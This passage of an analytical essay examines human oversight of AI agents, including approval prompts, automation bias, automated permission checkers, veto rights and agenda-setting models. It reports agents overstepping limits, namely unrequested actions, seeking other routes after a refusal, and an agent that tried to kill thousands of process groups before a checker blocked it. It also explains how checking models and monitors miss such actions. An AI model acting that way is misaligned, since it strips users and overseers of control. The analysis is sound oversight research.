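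The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted everything. Somebody protecting a year of their own work might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the automated check as part of Claude Code, and published these figures to explain why it was making the check the default. Manual approval also had worse results in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users could choose between the two, so the people and projects may have differed.

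Ordinary users did much better in a shorter experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions for email, a trip to the airport and similar errands, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action refused 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the rest. They could stay alert more easily than the programmers because they had only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third went beyond the user's instructions.

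Some of the seven may also not have been bad. Thirty of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 12 let the assistant read their bank transactions. Yan counted both as overreach, but people may have approved the call because they liked the idea, in which case they used the check as they should.

### What the person sees

People can refuse a bad proposal only if they can tell it is bad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In another group of 80, users had switched to automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

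Even a clear description of a single action may not be enough to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with the raw invoices.

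In an experiment with four versions of an approval screen, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. With a conventional request, people approved 55% of the unsafe actions. With a screen that repeated the user's original instruction and explained what the action would do in light of the earlier steps, they approved 24.2%. A third group saw the same facts in a chronological list and approved 32.5%. The difference between the last two results could be due to chance, so the evidence for giving people more information is stronger than the evidence for arranging it in a particular way.

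The fuller screen also took people about twice as long, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and made them refuse more of the good requests. Here is what the various catch rates would be worth to Ruth, if one proposal in ten were bad and the costs were as before:

| Checker | Bad proposals refused | Good proposals refused | Value per proposal, before attention costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 100% | 0% | £4.00 |
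| Everyday users, approving every action (Yan) | 59.6% | 5.9% | £1.85 |
| Volunteers, fuller screen (Hossain and colleagues) | 75.8% | 14.2% | £1.76 |
| Volunteers, conventional request (Hossain and colleagues) | 45.0% | 8.3% | £1.05 |
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | £0.27 |

Half of the proposals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, so people had good reason to be suspicious. They would probably refuse less often if unsafe proposals were rare. If only one proposal in a hundred were unsafe and people kept refusing at the same rates, both screens would do more harm than good, and the fuller screen would do more harm than the conventional one.

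*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle permissions, suggests that requests should also show whether the user could undo the action. This would help Ruth decide which requests need her attention most. The paper also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve out of habit or fatigue, or to get on with their work. An agent that stopped asking Ruth about purchases after fifty approvals could be acting on a preference she doesn't have.

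### Automation bias

Someone who has all the relevant information may still go along with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the others got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

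Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The gap probably overstates the bias. No group worked without ChatGPT, and the doctors with unaltered recommendations had useful help in all six cases, while a doctor who spotted every planted error would still have lacked good advice in three. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everybody took it.

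The bias is easier to isolate if people record their own answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a measurement in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's advice. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and from wrong to right in 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was correct, so the rate must have been higher when the advice was wrong.

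Experience seems to help people catch a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists still gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. So Ruth's approval will become a weaker check as her knowledge of insurance fades, even if she reads every message.

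### Asking only when the risk is high

If people get careless when an agent asks for approval too often, the agent could ask less. By the formula, a check is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than (*fG* + *k*) / (*cL* + *fG*). Ignoring the attention a check takes, an agent working for the person who catches 13.6% of bad proposals should ask about a possible £40 loss only if the proposal has more than a 5% chance of being bad. For a possible £4,000 loss, it should ask whenever the chance is more than about 1 in 1,800.

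Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a rule of this kind. They call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its delegation envelope. An action belongs in the envelope if it meets four conditions: it is what the person asked for, it rests on acceptable evidence, it uses a permitted method, and somebody with the authority to allow it has done so. Since an agent can rarely be certain of all this, it may act alone only if

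Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*)

where *R* is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as *R* rises. Changing the format of a document needs modest confidence, while a medical recommendation needs a great deal.

Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks a work trip after a meeting moves. If the new flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 more expensive, the agent may hold the fare without asking. It has to ask about anything else, including every international flight. They add that steps can be acceptable separately but not together. For instance, a company may let one employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment.

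No data support the rule yet, and it depends on the machine estimating its own chance of being wrong. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model score 125 actions by a programming agent for risk, most of them deliberately hard to judge. To catch every dangerous action, the agent would have had to ask for approval of nearly all the safe ones too.

Turan also simulated a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, until reliability reaches a minimum of 20%. When the agent asked for approval of every action, 57% of dangerous actions went through, compared with 42% when it asked about the riskiest 64% of actions. This pattern follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it needs testing on people.

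In one of Yan's groups, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. These people refused 53.9% of the seven, no more than the people who were asked about all 18 actions. Fewer requests didn't make them more careful, but perhaps 18 are too few to tire anybody.

#### Who draws the line

The threshold matters to Ruth's autonomy because whoever sets it decides which choices reach her. Yan let a third group set it themselves by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day.

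They then blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action, mainly because they approved 67% of the overreach the assistant asked them about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Yan can't say why they approved more. They felt about as much in control as the other groups, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a check protects someone.

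Perhaps people choose "ask" because it seems cautious and lets them avoid committing themselves. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for reading private information, even though every attempt to read it that day went beyond the task, so the rule would not have blocked anything the task needed. Or perhaps people want to decide case by case, even though they make worse decisions that way. If so, an envelope that spared them the requests would take away something they value.

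Some decisions may be too important to approve with a quick tap. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) suggest sorting an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. A hospital agent could read a patient's chart without asking and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it could never sign the discharge order, even if told to. Ruth could likewise forbid her agent to accept a place in a care home. She would then have to ring the home herself, so a mistaken tap could not send her mother there.

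The authority condition in the delegation envelope also helps Ruth's mother. Ruth may not be the right person to approve a scan, even if the agent is sure the scan is sensible and Ruth reads the request carefully. An agent that applied the condition properly would send the request to her mother.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

People seem to scrutinise plans much more than single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They appear to be exercising their power to decide, though the higher rate doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes. A plan may contain more to object to, and users may reject one simply to ask for changes.

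A plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single request for permission may not. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to reach their goal when a user refuses permission. If Ruth refuses to let her agent book a particular clinic, it may propose three more. If she sees a plan that begins "find a clinic within two miles", she can explain that her mother would rather travel further to see a doctor she knows.

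*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who supervise the plan closely so that they have less to supervise later. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also planned with their agents. These developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and to check less of the result, they sometimes assumed that the agent had followed the plan. That assumption is risky. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 runs in which programming agents often departed from the plans they had been given.

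Approving plans can also become a habit. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or going through the review quickly. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could reverse it. One of them estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved half an hour. In another company's system, engineers approved 82% of plans.

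Felder and colleagues built a tool that lets developers question a plan's assumptions, edit parts of it and say what the result must do. The 16 developers who tried it reported more control and commented more on how the software should behave, but they took longer. The extra time seems worthwhile here because the developers were shaping the work as well as approving it, though it would be excessive for a grocery order.

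An agent can also check in with the user partway through a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a model that places these checks where they minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. More frequent checks interrupt the person more but reduce the work that has to be redone after a mistake. Of 48 people who tried it, 39 preferred it to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time. Because the model minimises time, it would stop before a step that takes long to redo but might not stop before one that Ruth cares about.

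### Letting a second machine check

Anthropic sells an alternative in which a second model, instead of the user, approves most actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something it shouldn't. The checking model treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project, the checking model would block it from deleting the copies that colleagues share, because the user hasn't clearly agreed to that.

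If the system blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

An early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees. With that error rate and the 89% catch rate from the later test, the machine would be worth about £3.50 per proposal in Ruth's example, close to the perfect checker's £4. Adding the human testers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just six of the dangerous commands that the machine allowed.

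These figures compare the machine with people who mostly approved actions without checking them closely. The early version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and Anthropic says the checker shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked for a tidy-up but had never mentioned overwriting the project's history.

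#### Safety or autonomy

An automated check protects Ruth's safety. It can also protect non-alienation by blocking actions that don't fit what she asked for. If her agent tried to buy wine after she had told it to keep alcohol out of the house, a checker that compared the purchase with her instructions would stop it.

The checker does much less for Ruth's sovereignty. When it lets an email through, she hasn't approved that email and may not know it exists. She has the final say only over the instructions and the rules. Claude Code comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, all written by the company. Users can change them, but most probably won't. One category, sending private data outside, is blocked even if the user asks for it. The user can still leave automatic mode or run the command personally, so the block makes the action harder but leaves the decision with the user.

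The manual check also protects sovereignty less well than it appears to. Ruth keeps her sovereignty by Enoch's standard even when she taps "approve" without reading. But if her fiftieth approval of the day happens to suit her, that is mostly luck or good software, like the fluke bullseye of Enoch's archer. She loses much less when an automated check replaces that approval than when it replaces a decision she would have thought about, because she wasn't really using her power to approve.

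A second machine can also advise the person and leave the decision to them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors, who again received ChatGPT recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The doctors still made every diagnosis, but some may have deferred to the signal instead of ChatGPT. That would improve their results without making the judgement any more their own.

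For Ruth, the machine could check the 180 small decisions and leave her the handful a week that she has chosen to keep. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering a person several options instead of one to accept or reject, and grouping related actions so the person can judge them together. A request about her mother's care could then list three homes and the reasons for each, without recommending one. Ruth might choose no better than the agent would have, but she would have made the choice herself and could tell her mother how.

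## The right to veto or reverse a machine's decision

Suppose Ruth gets tired of approving her home insurance. She tells the agent to treat the renewal like her routine email, which it sends after ten minutes unless she stops it. In November, the agent messages her that it will renew with a particular firm at noon on Friday unless she objects. She has replaced a per-decision check with a veto right, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale, so the agent now treats her silence as consent. If she is too busy to read the message, she will still be insured, but perhaps by a firm she has never looked at.

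The British Parliament uses both arrangements to review laws it has delegated to others, as Mylovanov (2004) explains in *Veto-Based Delegation*. Under the affirmative procedure, a measure becomes law only if Parliament approves it. Under the negative procedure, it becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. Parliament can block a measure under either procedure, but under the negative procedure a measure that no member has read can take effect.

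Which arrangement suits Ruth better depends on the proposals she never gets round to reading. Suppose the agent makes 100 proposals, ten of them bad, and she reads 60% of each kind in time and judges those correctly. If nothing happens without her approval, 54 good proposals go ahead and no bad ones, but she misses out on the other 36 good ones. If everything goes ahead unless she objects, she gets all 90 good ones and four bad ones. At £10 for each good proposal, the 36 are worth £360, so the veto gives better results as long as a bad proposal costs less than £90. (This assumes that a good proposal is lost if she doesn't approve it in time. If she could approve it a day late at little cost, approval would look better.)

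Ruth's silence can count as consent only because she agreed beforehand that it would. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu argues that authority to act for someone can't come from their passively using a system or accepting a platform's terms wholesale. If the company had switched her insurance from approval to veto in a software update, her silence on Friday would show only that she hadn't replied.

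### The parts of a veto right

Mateescu also says that people must keep effective possibilities for "interruption, revision, and refusal". Ruth has these in practice only if several conditions are met, and her veto does very little if any one is missing.

To veto a decision, she needs notice before it takes effect. If the agent puts the insurance renewal in a weekly summary that arrives on Saturday, the policy starts before she hears about it. Too many notices can also prevent a veto, because she may miss the insurance message among sixty about groceries and email.

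To veto or reverse a machine's decision, a person needs time when she is awake, free and able to reach her phone. Ten minutes is enough on a bus but not during a two-hour meeting. A company could advertise an eight-hour window but open it at midnight, when she would sleep through most of it.

She needs information. If the message is only "Your home insurance renews on Friday", she has notice and time, but she can't tell that the insurer also insures new coal mines. She could find out by comparing the insurers herself, but she delegated that work.

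Ruth's objection has to stop the decision. If the company's system processes objections at six in the evening, a payment due at noon will still go through. Blocking one transaction isn't enough either, because the agent might renew the policy with a sister company an hour after Ruth vetoes the first insurer.

She also needs the power to undo a decision, because she will miss some messages, and some mistakes show up only later. For example, the full policy might arrive the next week and exclude her flat roof. If she can cancel within fourteen days and get her money back, she can fix the mistake with a phone call. Otherwise, she is committed for a year because she didn't read one message. The earlier window matters less when a decision can be undone easily and completely, but few can.

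Finally, Ruth must be able to use the veto without penalty. A £60 cancellation fee would lead her to keep many policies she dislikes, much as doctors had a reason not to ignore NarxCare because their licences were at risk. Losing cover can also be a penalty. If her old policy has run out and refusing the new one would leave the house uninsured, she will accept almost any policy.

### The power of whoever makes the offer

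In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a bad fallback can harm the person with the veto. They studied votes on public spending, such as those in American school districts where officials propose a budget and residents accept or reject it. If the residents reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The officials are the agenda setter because only they can put a proposal to a vote.

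Ruth can be in the same position as those residents. Suppose she spends £20 a month on prepared meals for her mother and would like to spend £50. The provider behind the agent earns a commission and would like her to spend £90. Only the agent can propose a change, and she can only accept or veto it. She minds overspending and underspending equally, so she will accept any amount that is no further from £50 than the present £20. The agent can therefore get her to accept £80.

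Ruth had notice, time, complete information and a working veto. She read the message carefully and made no mistake. Yet she is still £30 away from what she wanted, and the provider has received all the benefit of the change.

In general, let *v* be the amount she wants, *q* the status quo and *r* the amount the provider wants. If *q* is below *v* and *r* is above it, the outcome is

min(*r*, 2*v* − *q*)

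because 2*v* − *q* is as far above her ideal as the status quo is below it. With *v* at £50 and *r* at £90, the outcomes are:

| Present spending | Most she would accept | Outcome | Distance from the £50 she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £100 | £90 | £40 |
| £20 | £80 | £80 | £30 |
| £35 | £65 | £65 | £15 |
| £45 | £55 | £55 | £5 |

The provider can get more from a person whose present situation is worse. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will accept a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in poor condition, although standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge either way.

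They also reached the odd conclusion that voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them. Likewise, if Ruth gave up her veto over the first £45 the agent spends on meals each month, £45 would become the fallback, and she would accept at most £55. She would end up £5 from her ideal instead of £30.

A veto doesn't help at all if the status quo is already too high. Suppose her spending has crept up to £70. She would refuse any increase, and the provider has no reason to propose a cut, so nothing changes. She can't veto a proposal that nobody makes. She would face the same problem the month after accepting £80, since £80 would then be the status quo. (Romer and Rosenthal's model covers only a single vote.)

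Ruth therefore needs a good fallback and the ability to make her own proposals. With today's agents she can often just type "spend £50". The model applies when she can't, perhaps because the provider sells meals only in £20 and £80 bundles, or when she doesn't think to ask for something else. Both situations are more likely when the screen has only two buttons, "accept" and "refuse".

### What the agent knows about her

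In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer knows exactly what the voters want. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) analyzes what a proposer should do without that knowledge. An ambitious proposal then risks a veto, so the proposer often does better to compromise and offer a menu of options.

Suppose the provider thinks there is a three-in-four chance that Ruth wants to spend £30 on meals and a one-in-four chance that she wants to spend £50. If the agent proposes £80, she will accept only if she wants £50, and her spending will average £35. If it proposes £40, she will accept in both cases and spend £40. If it offers her a choice of £40 or £60, the average rises to £45, assuming as before that she goes along with the provider when two options suit her equally well. If she wants £50, she then spends £60 instead of the £80 she would have accepted. Under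 some conditions, the proposer's best menu lets the other person choose anything between the status quo and the proposer's ideal, so she often gets exactly what she wants.

So Ruth's veto is worth more if the provider knows less about her. Kartik and colleagues apply the model to a salesperson deciding which products to show, and find that every customer does at least as well when none of them reveal their tastes as when all of them do. But an agent that has read Ruth's email for three years may know quite precisely how much she would accept, and it needs much of that knowledge to choose well for her. She would be safer if the provider couldn't use what the agent learns about her to decide what to offer.

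The right to make counter-proposals can also backfire if the agent has information that Ruth doesn't. Suppose the right amount to spend on her mother's care changes every month and could be anything from £0 to £100. Only the agent can work it out, from her mother's appointments and shopping, and the agent always prefers to spend £10 more than is right. Ruth announces that if she vetoes a proposal, she will spend £90. The agent then proposes the right amount plus £10, up to a maximum of £90. If it proposes £60, Ruth can infer that £50 is right, but she accepts because a veto would mean spending £90. She usually overpays by £10, but the spending follows her mother's needs.

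If Ruth could replace the agent's figure with her own, she would cut £60 to £50. An agent that expected this would propose a higher figure next time, and she would soon learn very little from its proposals. Mylovanov's working paper shows that, in a setting like this one, extra power to overrule the agent would leave both sides worse off. The published article, *Veto-based delegation* (Mylovanov 2008), proves that someone who delegates to a better-informed agent, with no payments between them, can get the best available outcome by keeping a veto and choosing the right default. Ruth's default has to be unattractive in most months, because if it were £50, she would veto £60 and lose the benefit of what the agent knows.

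This is consistent with Romer and Rosenthal. Ruth knows how much she wants to spend on prepared meals, so a fallback close to that amount and a chance to name her own figure both help her. She doesn't know how much care her mother needs this month, so she does better to choose that default carefully and otherwise accept the agent's proposals. The result depends on her knowing roughly how far the agent's aims differ from hers, which users of commercial agents rarely know.

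A veto can be useful even if nobody uses it. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* shows that a veto can work better than full delegation because it deters the agent from proposing poor projects that it would otherwise have carried out. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, find that a veto can be the best arrangement when the person delegating is more risk-averse than the agent, as Ruth probably is about her own house. A record with no overrides therefore doesn't prove that her veto is worthless, although it could mean that she never reads the messages.

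### What overrides do to results

Most of the experimental evidence on overrides comes from studies in which people see a machine's answer and then make the final decision. It shows how well people choose when to disagree, but not whether they would notice a machine's decision in time to veto it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the human made the final decision. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

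The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on two of them, identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

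Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That judgment matters for vetoes because an override helps only if the person is right more than half the time when they use it. If they are right, vetoes are less likely to help with the tasks people have most reason to delegate, which are those a machine does better than they do.

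Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong.

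Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it supports giving Ruth full control of a few matters rather than letting her correct the agent on everything.

Laboratory tasks also leave out the best reason for a veto, which is that the person knows something the machine doesn't. Professionals often have such knowledge, unlike someone judging hotel reviews in an experiment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advisers worked with an algorithm to support students. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked. The paper also cites a less encouraging study by Sele and Chugunova, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

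Judges override machines quite often. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges in one study followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In another study, some judges outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. That study included only 62 judges, and a court can't easily tell in advance which of its judges will outperform the algorithm.

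### Faulty scores at a child welfare hotline

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice a machine's mistakes in real work. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses public records to give most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labels a case as a mandatory investigation if the score for the child's risk of ending up in care outside the home is 18 or more. The worker can still veto the investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

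The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some of the tool's database queries return zeros instead of the correct values, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

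The workers did much better than the paid testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, probably because the workers had their own evidence. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records. Unlike the testers, they were also responsible for the decision.

The study is limited because many of the errors were small and they didn't occur at random, so the affected cases may have differed in other ways. It also can't show that each override was right for the child. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that after the county introduced the tool, a larger share of the cases that workers chose to investigate later received services. This suggests that workers were choosing better, unless the scores also influenced who received services.

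The families had no veto. Workers who override a wrong score may spare a family an investigation, but overrides can also do harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on courts where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in incarceration. In Allegheny County, the tool did not significantly change disparities. When staff have the veto, the people affected depend on how staff use it, unless those people have a legal right to contest the decision.

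### From approving to interrupting

People who use agents every day tend to move from approval to something like a veto without anybody telling them to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows users of Claude Code as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more. They stepped in during about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops.)

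Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters but don't need to approve every action, and it argues against laws that would require such approval. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since customers get more from an agent that doesn't keep stopping.

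The data fit the company's interpretation but don't prove it. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Those who disliked the tool probably gave up long before their 750th session. An interruption also isn't always a veto. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Some stopped it because they had enough help to carry on alone. The figures also don't show how many bad actions people failed to interrupt.

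Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Most people won't watch a screen for that long, so they depend on the agent to tell them when something needs their attention. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. These stops are useful, but they mean the agent partly controls when the person with the veto is notified.

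The people in this study learned the tool when approval was the default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in automatic mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Beginners now start roughly where experienced users ended up, without first approving hundreds of commands. It isn't clear how much people learned from those approvals, since the testers caught so few dangerous commands. But if approving commands did help people learn when to interrupt, new users will have to learn that some other way.

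Anthropic acknowledges that software is also unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can run a program and see whether it works. Ruth can't test whether a reply to Owen was tactful, so she would have to wait for his answer, and he might not send one if she had offended him.

### Decisions that are too final or too fast

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and judged that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, if Ruth's agent took 50 actions a day, it would do something irreversible about every two and a half days. Her agent's rate would probably be higher. Almost half of the actions in the sample were software work, where people can often restore an earlier version, whereas Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

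If nobody can undo an action, the person has to be able to veto it before it takes effect. The ten-minute hold on Ruth's email gives her time to do this. She could ask for a longer hold on messages to people she rarely writes to, since they are less likely to overlook a strange reply. But for some decisions, no hold is long enough for the agent to safely treat her silence as consent. If the agent planned to give up her mother's place on a care home's waiting list while Ruth was ill for a week, she might not object in time. The agent should need her approval for that.

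Many actions are only partly reversible. If the agent accepts Owen's invitation on Ruth's behalf and she cancels the next day, her diary is restored, but Owen may already have paid a babysitter. Similarly, a shop's refund policy returns the buyer's money but doesn't make up for anyone's lost time. When a decision involves other people, undoing it can shift the burden to someone who never agreed to the delegation.

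Other decisions happen too quickly for a veto. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically spent 16 seconds on each conventional request. At that pace, if an agent made forty changes in a minute, a person would get through three or four of them in that time. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check blocked the commands, but a person relying on the interrupt button would probably have been too late.

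People can still control fast decisions by setting limits in advance and correcting mistakes afterwards. Ruth can cap what the agent may spend in an hour, and she can pause it if something looks wrong. When her bank's software blocks her card within a second of a suspicious payment, she has no chance to object, but she can ring up and have it unblocked. This works because the block is easy to reverse. If a decision is both fast and irreversible, she can rely only on advance limits, and she has to foresee the problem to set them. It is often simpler to slow the machine down. Hardly anything Ruth's agent does for her needs to happen within a second, so the company could add a delay.

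Sometimes, though, a short veto window is right. Suppose Ruth's mother wears an alarm that detects falls and calls an ambulance after thirty seconds unless she presses a button. If the alarm needed her approval, it would avoid false alarms, but it would do nothing if she were unconscious. Her silence is a good reason to send help, and if she is fine, the ambulance can turn round.

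## Rights of people about whom a machine decides

Ruth's mother can cancel the ambulance because she is wearing the alarm. When an employer, a lender or the state hands a decision to a machine, the person affected usually has no way to cancel it. Suppose Ruth asks her bank for £12,000 to build a downstairs bathroom so that her mother can stay at home longer, and the bank's software refuses within a second. The bank adopted the software freely, knows roughly how it works and can switch it off. None of that is true of Ruth, and the bank can't consent on her behalf.

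The bank could answer that the money is its own and that Ruth has no right to borrow it. That is a fair point about one private lender, but it doesn't apply to a court or a benefits office, whose decisions people can't decline. The bank could also claim that Ruth accepted its methods when she applied, but how much that acceptance counts depends on where else she could borrow. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop on such decisions in which a German participant pointed out that an applicant can now try three institutions with different criteria, but if they all used the same system, a thousand applications would get the same answer.

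The argument from better decisions doesn't justify the bank's refusal either, because the decisions may be better only for the bank. Susienka points out in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a lender may set up its system to avoid risky borrowers even if it also turns away safe ones. Suppose the bank earns £600 on each loan that is repaid and loses £6,000 on each default. If it lends to 100 people who each have a 10% chance of defaulting, it gains £54,000 from 90 of them and loses £60,000 on the other ten. It does better to refuse all 100, and Ruth could be one of the 90 who would have repaid, even if the system estimated everyone's risk perfectly.

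So accuracy can help to justify the decision to Ruth only if somebody has also considered the harm of wrongly refusing her. Even an accurate system makes mistakes, and she needs to know the reasons for the decision to find out whether it was one. The bank may, for example, have recorded a debt as hers when it belongs to somebody else at her address. The reasons are of little use to her unless she can take an objection to a person who can change the outcome and has to answer for it. European and British law protect parts of this process in different ways.

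### The European ban and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit is a standard example.

An organisation may let a machine decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

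The ban resembles a per-decision check, since the decision can't take effect until a human has taken part in it. The exceptions work more like a veto right, because the machine's decision stands unless the affected person objects. The ban differs greatly from Ruth's arrangements with her agent, though, because the human who takes part works for the organisation, and the affected person may never meet them.

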